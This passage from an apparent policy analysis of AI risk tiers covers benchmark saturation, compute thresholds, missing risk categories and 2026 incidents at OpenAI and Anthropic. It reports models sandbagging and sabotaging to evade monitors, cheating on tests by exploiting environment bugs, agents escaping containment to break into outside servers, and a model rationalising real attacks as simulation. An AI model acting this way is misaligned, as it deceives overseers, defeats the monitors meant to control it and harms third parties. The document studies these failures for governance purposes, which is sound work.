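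Some work with Astra was therefore under way without the controls that OpenAI judged necessary for a Critical model. OpenAI has not said when Astra gained the relevant abilities, so outsiders cannot tell how long this lasted. OpenAI reached its conclusion on the evening of 6 August, after a few days of tests, and acted quickly. But it had not built everything the Critical tier required, even though it had published the tier long before. On 18 August, a "significant number" of training and testing jobs were still on hold because engineers had not yet moved them to more secure systems.

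The partial pause also did less than the rule on halting development requires on its most natural reading. OpenAI stopped work that failed its new controls and continued smaller-scale work that met them. It could argue that the rule no longer applied because it had specified a Critical standard by then. If so, the company wrote the standard under pressure to resume work, when it already had a model that the standard might cover.

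The tier probably helped in August, though it is hard to say how much. The two-week training pause followed the break-in, which did not involve Astra, and according to the system card, the first round of new controls came before the finding that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI attributes the delay to both the break-in and the finding. The strongest evidence that the tier helped is the extra monitoring requirement for Astra, which OpenAI introduced as a direct result of the 7 August finding. The defined Critical level also made it harder to treat Astra as just another strong model and gave the public a warning four weeks before release.

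OpenAI seems to have applied the definition cautiously. Its experts set Astra to work on a browser, and after 29 hours it produced an attack that escaped the browser's protective sandbox. They then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the normal defences, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. It also took full control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 realistic challenges, against 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. A company could have cited these last two results as grounds for calling the model High.

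The cautious designation led OpenAI to limit the advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might block legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. Astra's other safeguards would still have to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve.

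The 27 days from warning to release are a poor estimate of L, because OpenAI was adding to safeguards it had been building since at least February. A developer starting from nothing would need much longer. The work was also unfinished. In September, OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

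### What more frequent tests can shorten

Developers can reply that they don't have to wait six months, or until release, to test a model. OpenAI's framework describes two kinds of test: quick automated ones, which the company can repeat for each new model, and slower investigations by experts. A developer could run the quick tests throughout training and call in the experts when a score approached the warning level. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar change made after July. The company now evaluates models and safeguards at each stage, and a model needs a safety review before it can move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release.

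More frequent testing works well when ability grows steadily. If ability doubles every four months and safeguards take six months to prepare, switching from six-monthly to monthly tests reduces the required factor from 8 to 3.4. Continuous testing would reduce it only to 2.8, because safeguards would still take six months to prepare. If the developer also cut that preparation time to one month, monthly tests would require a factor of 1.4.

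Some of the delays involve physical work or outside people, and testing the model more often doesn't shorten them. Isolating thousands of computing jobs takes time, as do laboratory studies of whether a model helps people handle dangerous organisms. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology on the basis of question-and-answer tests, while accepting that further laboratory studies might change that conclusion. Acting on the quick result, then relaxing restrictions if the slow study is reassuring, takes the slow study out of T but leads to some unnecessary restrictions.

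After a model's release, better software may bring out more of its abilities, and frequent tests during training do not shorten the time between checks in that period. OpenAI says it watches for such improvements and repeats its tests as needed, but outsiders may find a new method first.

Testing may also come too late for dangers that arise during training, because a test can detect a new ability only once the model has it, and by then the model may have used it. Constant safeguards are more useful against these dangers. Since the July break-in, OpenAI has decided to train frontier models without live internet access, and it has its strongest models try to break out of the training environment. These precautions apply before anyone knows which tier a model will reach, so if they work, there is almost no wait for safeguards.

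OpenAI's leaders have since proposed a common rule that would require developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. That would move L ahead of the crossing, but a developer would still need to predict which training run would cross the threshold. InfoCom notes that OpenAI did not say how anyone would enforce such limits.

Safeguards prepared in advance can also become less effective as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI did not find that Astra did this on its own initiative, and in most tests it respected security rules better than Sol. But a developer that relies on monitoring to shorten its response time has to check its monitors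 against each new model, and replacing a monitor that no longer works adds to L.

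## Whether the tests can still tell which tier a model is in

A developer can keep a safety margin only if it can measure how close a model is to the limit. Critics say tests built for earlier models no longer give a usable measurement. The evidence supports this claim for software tasks that would take a person more than about two working days. In biology, the most realistic tests take so long that developers have replaced the models by the time the results appear.

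### METR's time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays experienced professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It has the model try each task six times, then fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Nearly all the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

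A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours; AI agents usually work several times faster. The 50% success rate used to define the horizon is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon as METR then estimated it, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. A model that stays below a 50% threshold may therefore be completely reliable at some of the tasks that worry people.

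The curve becomes hard to place once a model succeeds at nearly every task. Suppose the odds of success halve whenever a task gets twice as long, and the longest tasks in the test take 16 hours. A model that completes 80% of those has odds of 4 to 1, which fall to even after two more doublings, so its horizon is 64 hours. If it completes 90%, its odds are 9 to 1 and its horizon is 144 hours. With 31 long tasks, the difference between 80% and 90% is about three successes.

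In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its test from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR already called the new version "nearly saturated". On 8 May, a little over three months after the enlargement, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

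METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. Cheating means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. Sol's test result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
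| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement, and it is not obvious which one a developer should use for a risk tier. A model that breaks the rules has not shown that it can do the task as set. But if the tier is about hacking, a model that finds and exploits a flaw in its test environment has shown some of the ability the tier is meant to cover, even though the exploit counts as a failure under METR's usual rule.

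Other tests have become too easy just as fast. Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of them. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the set in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated about 14 months after its launch.

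*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a set of tasks that models must do without writing out their reasoning. This ability is relevant to safety because people who monitor a model can read the reasoning it writes down. Using data up to April 2026, the test's designers had predicted that time horizons without written reasoning could exceed seven minutes by 2028. Their rough estimate for Astra is 15 to 40 minutes, and they can't be more exact because Astra completes nearly all the tasks.

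METR has built harder tests. Its November 2026 update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, so models still have room to improve on tasks that call for judgement. But these tests take longer to make and mark. A task that takes an expert 160 hours requires four weeks of paid work for a single human attempt, and somebody has to grade the open-ended answers. The METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

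### Errors in the tests themselves

Even below the ceiling, the measurement is rough. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest. When it revised the test in January, it removed 15 tasks and changed 53, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or the task was easy to cheat on. The revision raised GPT-5's estimated horizon from 138 minutes to 214 and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 from 8.5 to 3.6. If a tier had started at three hours, the revision would have moved GPT-5 into it without any change to the model.

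Analysts disagree about the direction of the remaining error. METR (2026) thinks that correcting for uncertainty about human times might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though it cannot rule out anything from 0% to 60%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blogger's reanalysis of the data (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that accounting for people who tried a task and failed would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of eight hours, where METR's sample cyber tier begins, could then correspond to a true horizon of anywhere from three and a half to 18 hours.

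The same reanalysis found that the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation. Researchers therefore know fairly well how fast models are improving, which determines how wide a margin should be. They are much less sure of a model's present level, which is awkward for thresholds because that level determines the model's tier.

Equal multiples of task length may not be equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. A margin from one hour to eight, for example, is unaffected, but a developer that extrapolated from progress made when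 models could handle only three-minute tasks would have been misled.

A horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR (2026) found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when models had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, on research tasks from the company's own work, its agents completed 46% of those lasting two to four hours by themselves in October 2026, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those lasting four to eight hours. These rates are far lower than the benchmark would suggest. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark-based horizons with internal figures from OpenAI and Google, and estimates the gap at a factor of 33 to 41 at 80% reliability.

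Naam's comparison is a good reason to distrust the benchmark as a measure of automated research, where objectives are vague and success takes time to confirm. It applies less to hacking, because an attacker knows at once whether a break-in has worked and a model can keep trying until it does, much as it can on METR's tasks. The same time horizon may therefore exaggerate the danger in the automated research tier but measure it fairly well in the hacking tier.

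Faulty questions have spoiled other well-known tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that developers had long used to compare models. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had scoring tests that rejected correct solutions. Those defective problems make up about 16% of the whole test, so a model would need luck, or memory of the expected answer, to score much above 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch's June 2026 revision of FrontierMath corrected errors in 42% of its problems.

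These two defects distort scores in opposite directions. A model that remembers the answers looks more able than it is, which could trigger unnecessary precautions. A scoring test that rejects correct solutions makes a model look less able than it is, which is the more dangerous error for a threshold. OpenAI looked for this second defect only among the problems that models kept failing, where a developer who wanted to show that a model was safe would have the least reason to look.

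### A laboratory trial of novices

Written tests measure a model's knowledge of biology, but a tier for biological weapons concerns what a person can do with the model's help. The only large randomised trial of that question in a real laboratory appears to be *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience were given a series of tasks that together resemble a virology workflow. They were randomly assigned to a group that could use language models or to one that had only the internet. The plan was registered in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

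The study mainly measured how many participants completed the core workflow. In the group with language models, 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, or about four people versus five (p = 0.76). The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

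So few people finished that a standard approximation gives a wide 95% interval, roughly 0.2 to 2.8, for the ratio of the two completion rates. If a regulator allowed a model to at most double a novice's chance of success, this trial could not show that mid-2025 models were under the limit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, the researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as they had.

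The trial is still informative about the models of 2025. Those models did very well on written biology tests, and a developer who relied on the tests alone might have expected a much larger effect in the lab. Some obstacles, such as the need for manual skill, would remain even if a later model answered questions better.

The trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026 cannot set an upper limit on what later models add. By the time it appeared, developers had released stronger models and people had had more practice using them. The mid-2025 result might still hold for the models of late 2026, or a better model might have removed the one difficulty that stopped most participants. Only another trial could settle this, and no comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared. If each trial takes eight months from start to publication, as this one did, and developers release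 major models every few months, the published result will always describe an earlier generation. Researchers could shorten the delay by keeping a laboratory and a protocol ready and by giving regulators interim results before publication.

### Abilities that testers fail to bring out

A model may fail a test because the testers used it badly. Ziosi and colleagues point out that testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than people will give it after release, and that small differences in wording or software can change the score. METR saw a mild version of this when it changed its testing software. It ran five models on the same tasks with both the old and new software, and two did significantly better with the old. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with the old software and 6.0 with the new.

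A safety margin is supposed to allow for capabilities the tests miss, but nobody knows how much to allow, because testers learn what they missed only when someone else finds it.

It is harder to tell which tier a model is in when the model recognises that it is being tested. METR reports that Sol showed considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about its test environment. A model that can tell a test from real use could behave better in the test, or deliberately do worse, as Astra could when testers told it to.

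METR took some comfort from how openly Sol cheated and from the fact that OpenAI noticed and reported it, because more serious tendencies would then probably have come to light too. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. On that reasoning, both bad and clean results are hard to interpret. METR thinks evaluators can only resolve this with deep access to a company's internal systems, which an ordinary test before release does not give them.

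### How people assign a tier when the tests do not settle it

In November 2025 METR could still base a judgement largely on its own measurement. It estimated that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was between 75 and 350 minutes, and concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement in line with the trend. Seven months later METR had no usable horizon estimate for Sol, but it still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied instead on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

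The conclusion may well be right, but the trend is poor evidence for it. Testers evaluate a new model partly to find out whether it has departed from the trend. If they assume it hasn't whenever their measurement fails, they will be right most of the time but will miss the departures that a threshold is meant to catch. The benchmark scores are better evidence, provided a much stronger model could still have scored noticeably higher on those benchmarks.

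*System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) describes a small trial in which participants drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those with Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. When Anthropic switched on stronger protections in May 2025, it said it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its threshold, though it did not claim that the model had done so.

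In June 2026, Anthropic faced a similar decision one tier higher. It wrote in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

Those two statements are compatible, because a model could save a capable team months of work on a known weapon and contribute nothing to the design of a new one. No laboratory can safely and fully test whether a model can help design a new weapon, so the decision has to rest on partial tests and on experts' interpretation of them. Experts who watch a model work may notice that its ideas are derivative or that it misses errors a specialist would catch. No multiple-choice score would reveal those weaknesses, but outsiders cannot reproduce an expert's judgement.

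The same test results can put a model on either side of a threshold, depending on the burden of proof. "We cannot rule it out" means that a developer must show a model to be below the threshold, and doubt leads to more precautions. "The model has not crossed it" can mean the same thing if the developer has strong evidence of safety, but it can also mean only that nobody has demonstrated the danger. Anyone who applied the first standard to a model that significantly helps well-resourced groups would need very good evidence to rule out the next tier. OpenAI used the first standard when it treated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity even though the model had failed some of the hardest challenges. A safety framework should state which standard applies at each tier.

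A dispute at Anthropic in autumn 2026 shows that even a precise threshold can leave room for disagreement about whether it has been crossed. Anthropic's policy sets a limit for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research by AI. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company crosses that limit when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company. Its main estimate, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

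The limit of two lies inside that interval. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already passed its early-warning threshold for automated research. Cotra's reading seems more natural, since the policy covers progress the company expects as well as progress it observes. But "twice as fast" also assumes that each point on the benchmark index represents the same amount of progress, which nobody has shown.

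Hardly anyone outside a developer can check which tier its model is in. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing it could show competitors how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He promised a report on where the company stands against its own policy. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who said METR's report "is missing too much".

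As judgement replaces measurement, it matters more who does the judging. The EU's AI Office has proposed scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and their financial and managerial independence from the developer, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The scores would help the Office decide how much weight to give an expert's opinion, though an independent expert with a saturated test would still have to guess which tier a model is in.

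### What a saturated test can still do

Defenders of thresholds can reply that a saturated test leads to more caution. If the developer has to show that a model is below the limit and can no longer do so with the test, it must treat the model as dangerous. This happened with Opus 4, and the tests being too easy did not leave anyone less protected.

Even if a test flags almost every dangerous model, a flag becomes weaker evidence of danger as harmless models improve and are flagged too. Suppose, for illustration, that one new model in five is dangerous, and that a test flags 99% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. A flagged model then has a 71% chance of being dangerous. If harmless models later improve until the test flags 95% of them, that chance falls to 21%, barely above the 20% chance before testing.

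A developer that applies strong precautions to every flagged model is at least as safe as before. This works well when one set of precautions is enough for every model above the limit and has few enough drawbacks to use widely. Filters that block dangerous biology questions nearly meet those conditions. A company can run them on all its strong models without knowing which would help a criminal most, though they also block some legitimate research.

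The reply fails when precautions have to increase with the danger. Filters that are adequate for a model just above the limit may be inadequate for one far above it, and the saturated test gives both the same score. The developer also needs to know whether the model has reached the next tier. If the test for that tier is saturated too, the "cannot rule out" standard puts every new model in the highest tier. The framework may then require the company to stop, and the company must either do so or find grounds for a different standard. Regulators also can no longer compare companies or notice that one model has leapt ahead of the rest.

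Better reporting would reduce some of this uncertainty. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), finds that companies' biological evaluations are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and formats differ. It recommends both a standard format for reporting uplift and a set of capability thresholds, each tied to a specific response. Those thresholds would also force a company to say in advance what it will do when a test is inconclusive. Old tests still work well for clearing small or cheap models that score far below the limit, so developers could keep them for that and reserve expert time and laboratory trials for models those tests can't clear.

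## Risks that no tier names

Even a perfect test can only place a model in a tier that someone has defined, and only if the rules apply to that model. The tiers can miss a danger because the model is too small for the rules to cover, because nobody listed the danger, or because the harm happens before the company releases the model.

### Models too small for the rules

The AI Act classifies models by whether they are general-purpose and, if so, whether they pose systemic risk. As a rough guide, a model is general-purpose under the Commission's guidelines if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Regulators presume that it also poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer whose model stays below 10^25 FLOP normally needs no tiers.

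California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but requires only those with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar thresholds. Revenue indicates whether a company can afford to comply, but is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A start-up funded by investors, with little revenue, could train a very large model without publishing any tiers, though in California it would still have to report serious incidents.

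Lawmakers had practical reasons for choosing training compute. According to *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from the Canadian AI developer Cohere, regulators can count it, outsiders can check it, and a company often knows the figure early in development. But the paper argues that training compute is a poor guide to ability. Developers can improve a model by cleaning its data, training it on a stronger model's output or giving it tools, often with little extra training compute. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Anyone can check that comparison, though Cohere has an interest in the question because it sells models that such rules could cover.

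Cohere published the paper in July 2024, two months before OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Those models have made training compute a worse guide, because they get better answers by computing for longer when someone uses them, which adds nothing to the training total. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, more than tripled when testers allowed it more reasoning, with no change in its training compute.

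A fixed compute threshold also becomes easier to stay under as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halved each year, a dangerous model that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train in 2024, twice the EU threshold, would take 5 × 10^24 in 2026, half the threshold. The rules would still cover the leading companies, because they keep training larger models, but would miss developers who reproduce an older model's abilities with compute below the threshold. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* adds that the rules could also miss a small system built deep into critical infrastructure, and that the EU's threshold is already under scrutiny for revision.

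Specialised models can also fall outside the risk tiers. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examine ESM3, a family of models that design proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, shape or function, and ESM3 fills in the rest. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They base this on ESM3's documentation and their own judgement, not on experiments, and they acknowledge that other researchers think such tools are unlikely to add much real danger. This is weak evidence that ESM3 is dangerous, but it is a reason for someone to check, and the AI Act does not appear to require anyone to do so.

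ESM3 has some features of a general-purpose model. A recital of the Act suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on large amounts of data, should count as general, and even the smallest version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion. But ESM3 does not process or generate human language, and the guidelines exclude models trained specifically to simulate physical systems.

Qureshi and colleagues give the training compute of the smallest version as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of the EU limit. That figure probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token of training data. For the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens, this gives about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 1/1,500 of the limit. That would also put it below the 10^23 FLOP guideline for a general-purpose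 model. This matters because anyone can download the smallest version, while the company offers the larger ones only through an online service with safety filters.

President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a lower compute threshold for models that use biological sequence data (10^23 FLOP) than for other models (10^26 FLOP). The lower threshold would have covered the largest ESM3 model but probably not the downloadable one.

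The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria mention biological sequences as a type of input, but the model must still be general-purpose and match the most advanced general-purpose models in abilities or impact. ESM3 is at the frontier only in protein design. Qureshi and colleagues want the Commission to interpret "general-purpose" more broadly, designate ESM3, and revise its guidelines. The Commission can revise them alone because they are not binding. Even then, designation would come too late to control the copies of ESM3's smallest version that people already have.

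### Dangers missing from the list

The Code's list of compulsory risks became shorter during drafting. The first draft had six categories, according to Hugging Face. OpenAI's list, revised in April 2025, overlaps with both versions but matches neither.

| Risk | Code, first draft | Code, final | OpenAI's tiers since April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Chemical and biological only |
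| Cyber offence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | No separate tier |
| Manipulation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Automated AI research | Yes | No | Yes, as self-improvement |
| Large-scale discrimination | Yes | No | No |

OpenAI tracked persuasion until that revision, when it moved the subject out of its Preparedness Framework and said it would rely on usage rules, such as limits on political campaigning, and on investigations of misuse. Under the revised framework, OpenAI sets tiers for a risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was already possible, and either sudden or irreversible. Propaganda that slowly shifts the opinions of millions of people would be unlikely to meet the last condition, however much damage it did. Three months later, the Code made harmful manipulation a risk that signatories must cover, so OpenAI, which signed it, needs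 tiers for manipulation in Europe that its main framework lacks.

The Code's drafters do not seem to have published a full explanation for the short list, but one reason may be the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. Such a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Discrimination fits this definition badly because small, old models can discriminate too. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* objects to the definition for that reason. A short list is also more practical, because each compulsory risk needs its own scenarios, tests and tiers, and companies and the AI Office have a limited number of experts. The Code still requires each company to look for other risks, but the company decides what it has found.

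Hugging Face suspected another reason, that the drafters had chosen categories the largest developers already accepted. The final list only partly supports this. Its weapons and cyber offence categories match OpenAI's framework, but the drafters left out automated research, which OpenAI tracks, and kept manipulation after OpenAI had dropped it.

Hugging Face thought the draft almost entirely missed the most likely source of large-scale harm, which was companies putting immature AI into widespread use. One of its examples was faulty AI-written code causing an outage like the one that followed a defective CrowdStrike update in 2024. It also worried that small developers would struggle to find shared, open methods for dealing with risks that lacked good evidence. Hugging Face hosts models by many such developers and has an interest in lighter duties for them. It called loss of control "a speculative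 notion" that lacked a clear definition, and nineteen months later OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* makes a broader objection, drawn from banking. Financial regulators use "systemic" for the breakdown of a whole system, such as a chain of bank failures, while the AI Act ties systemic risk to the abilities of individual models. If many employers used models trained on similar data, they could all reject the same kinds of applicant, even if each model was in its developer's lowest tier. Interactions between different companies' agents could also cause failures that no single developer's tests would reveal. The EU's Digital Services Act covers some harms of this kind, including those to fundamental rights, elections and children, but its duties to address them fall on platforms and search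 engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, not on model developers as such.

Adding these harms to the tier system might not help much. Tiers based on ability work when more ability means more danger, as with hacking. But a more capable model is not necessarily more discriminatory, and the damage depends heavily on who uses it and for what. Rules for employers, banks or platforms may suit such harms better, provided someone writes and enforces them.

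### Harm before release

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. The test agents were not supposed to have internet access, and many were not supposed to have contact with one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they found ways around both restrictions, shared what they learned and broke into outside systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

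The agents were mostly trying to cheat. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Many agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the scoring software would require more. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings.

An internal team at OpenAI noticed forbidden internet access in late May, and on 27 June on-call staff looked at an alert and decided that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July and connected the activity to the break-in on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

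OpenAI had a cyber tier, but the safeguards for a High model apply mainly at release, and the company never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage. OpenAI describes that model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had not classed as Critical, so the stricter rules for development probably did not apply. The model ran without the protections OpenAI puts on the models its customers use, and nobody had switched on the company's usual monitoring for these tests.

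The Code lists both cyber offence and loss of control, so the EU had at least named the danger. But The Next Web points out that the Act's duties to report serious incidents and secure a model apply only once the model is on the market. The Commission may therefore have a firmer basis for acting over Sol, a public model that played a smaller part in the break-in, than over the research model. *Regulating AI Agents* identifies a more general weakness in the Act, which relies on a system having clear boundaries and a fairly stable risk profile when a company deploys it. OpenAI's agents acted outside their assigned tasks and environment before anyone had deployed them.

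After OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed its own records of 141,006 test runs and found that six had led to break-ins at three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models were supposed to attack fictional companies in a closed environment run by an outside contractor. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the contractor, the environment was connected to the internet, though the models had been told it was not.

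The three models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company's systems but carried on, and obtained several hundred rows of data. Mythos 5 considered that it might be doing real harm, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. Software it published ran on 15 real systems. A newer internal model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic cautions that three uncontrolled cases can't show that newer models behave better.

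Anthropic says its models used only basic methods. A tier reserved for exceptional hacking ability would therefore not have caught this danger, because much weaker models could have done similar damage if somebody had told them to attack and left the connection open. The risk depended on the model's ability, its behaviour and the security of the test environment, but a capability threshold measures only ability.

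These incidents also show that the pre-release tests meant to decide which precautions a model needs can themselves require those precautions. To find out what the model can do, testers remove its safeguards and have it attempt difficult attacks before anyone knows how dangerous it is.

### The pauses that followed

OpenAI (2026) announced on 28 July that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model. It then paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run. It now requires monitoring of its most capable training runs, which adds about 20% to their computing cost, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. After one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

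In September, another OpenAI model used a configuration error during training to gain limited internet access. A monitor detected it, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models until 1 October, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The company has since introduced a central control that can stop any research job within 35 seconds of the decision, and the models also stop if the control fails. In the earlier case, nearly eight weeks passed between the first forbidden internet access and the shutdown.

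Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records. Nolan (2026) reports that the company also paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks. The training pause followed the three break-ins and a separate incident that the UK's AISI reported on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that AISI's test deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, which the model used to take unauthorised actions. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that testing resumed around the end of August with new rules for outside testers, and that Anthropic moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security.

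Both companies acted mainly in response to accidents, although OpenAI's finding that Astra might be Critical led to some of its August controls. Neither company seems to have promised beforehand that a break-in by a model under test would stop training, or for how long. OpenAI's 30-minute rule comes close to such a promise. It is a threshold set in advance and based on an event instead of an ability, so it works without anyone knowing which tier the model is in. But it applies only to alerts that the monitor raises and staff rate as severe.

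### Looking for unlisted dangers

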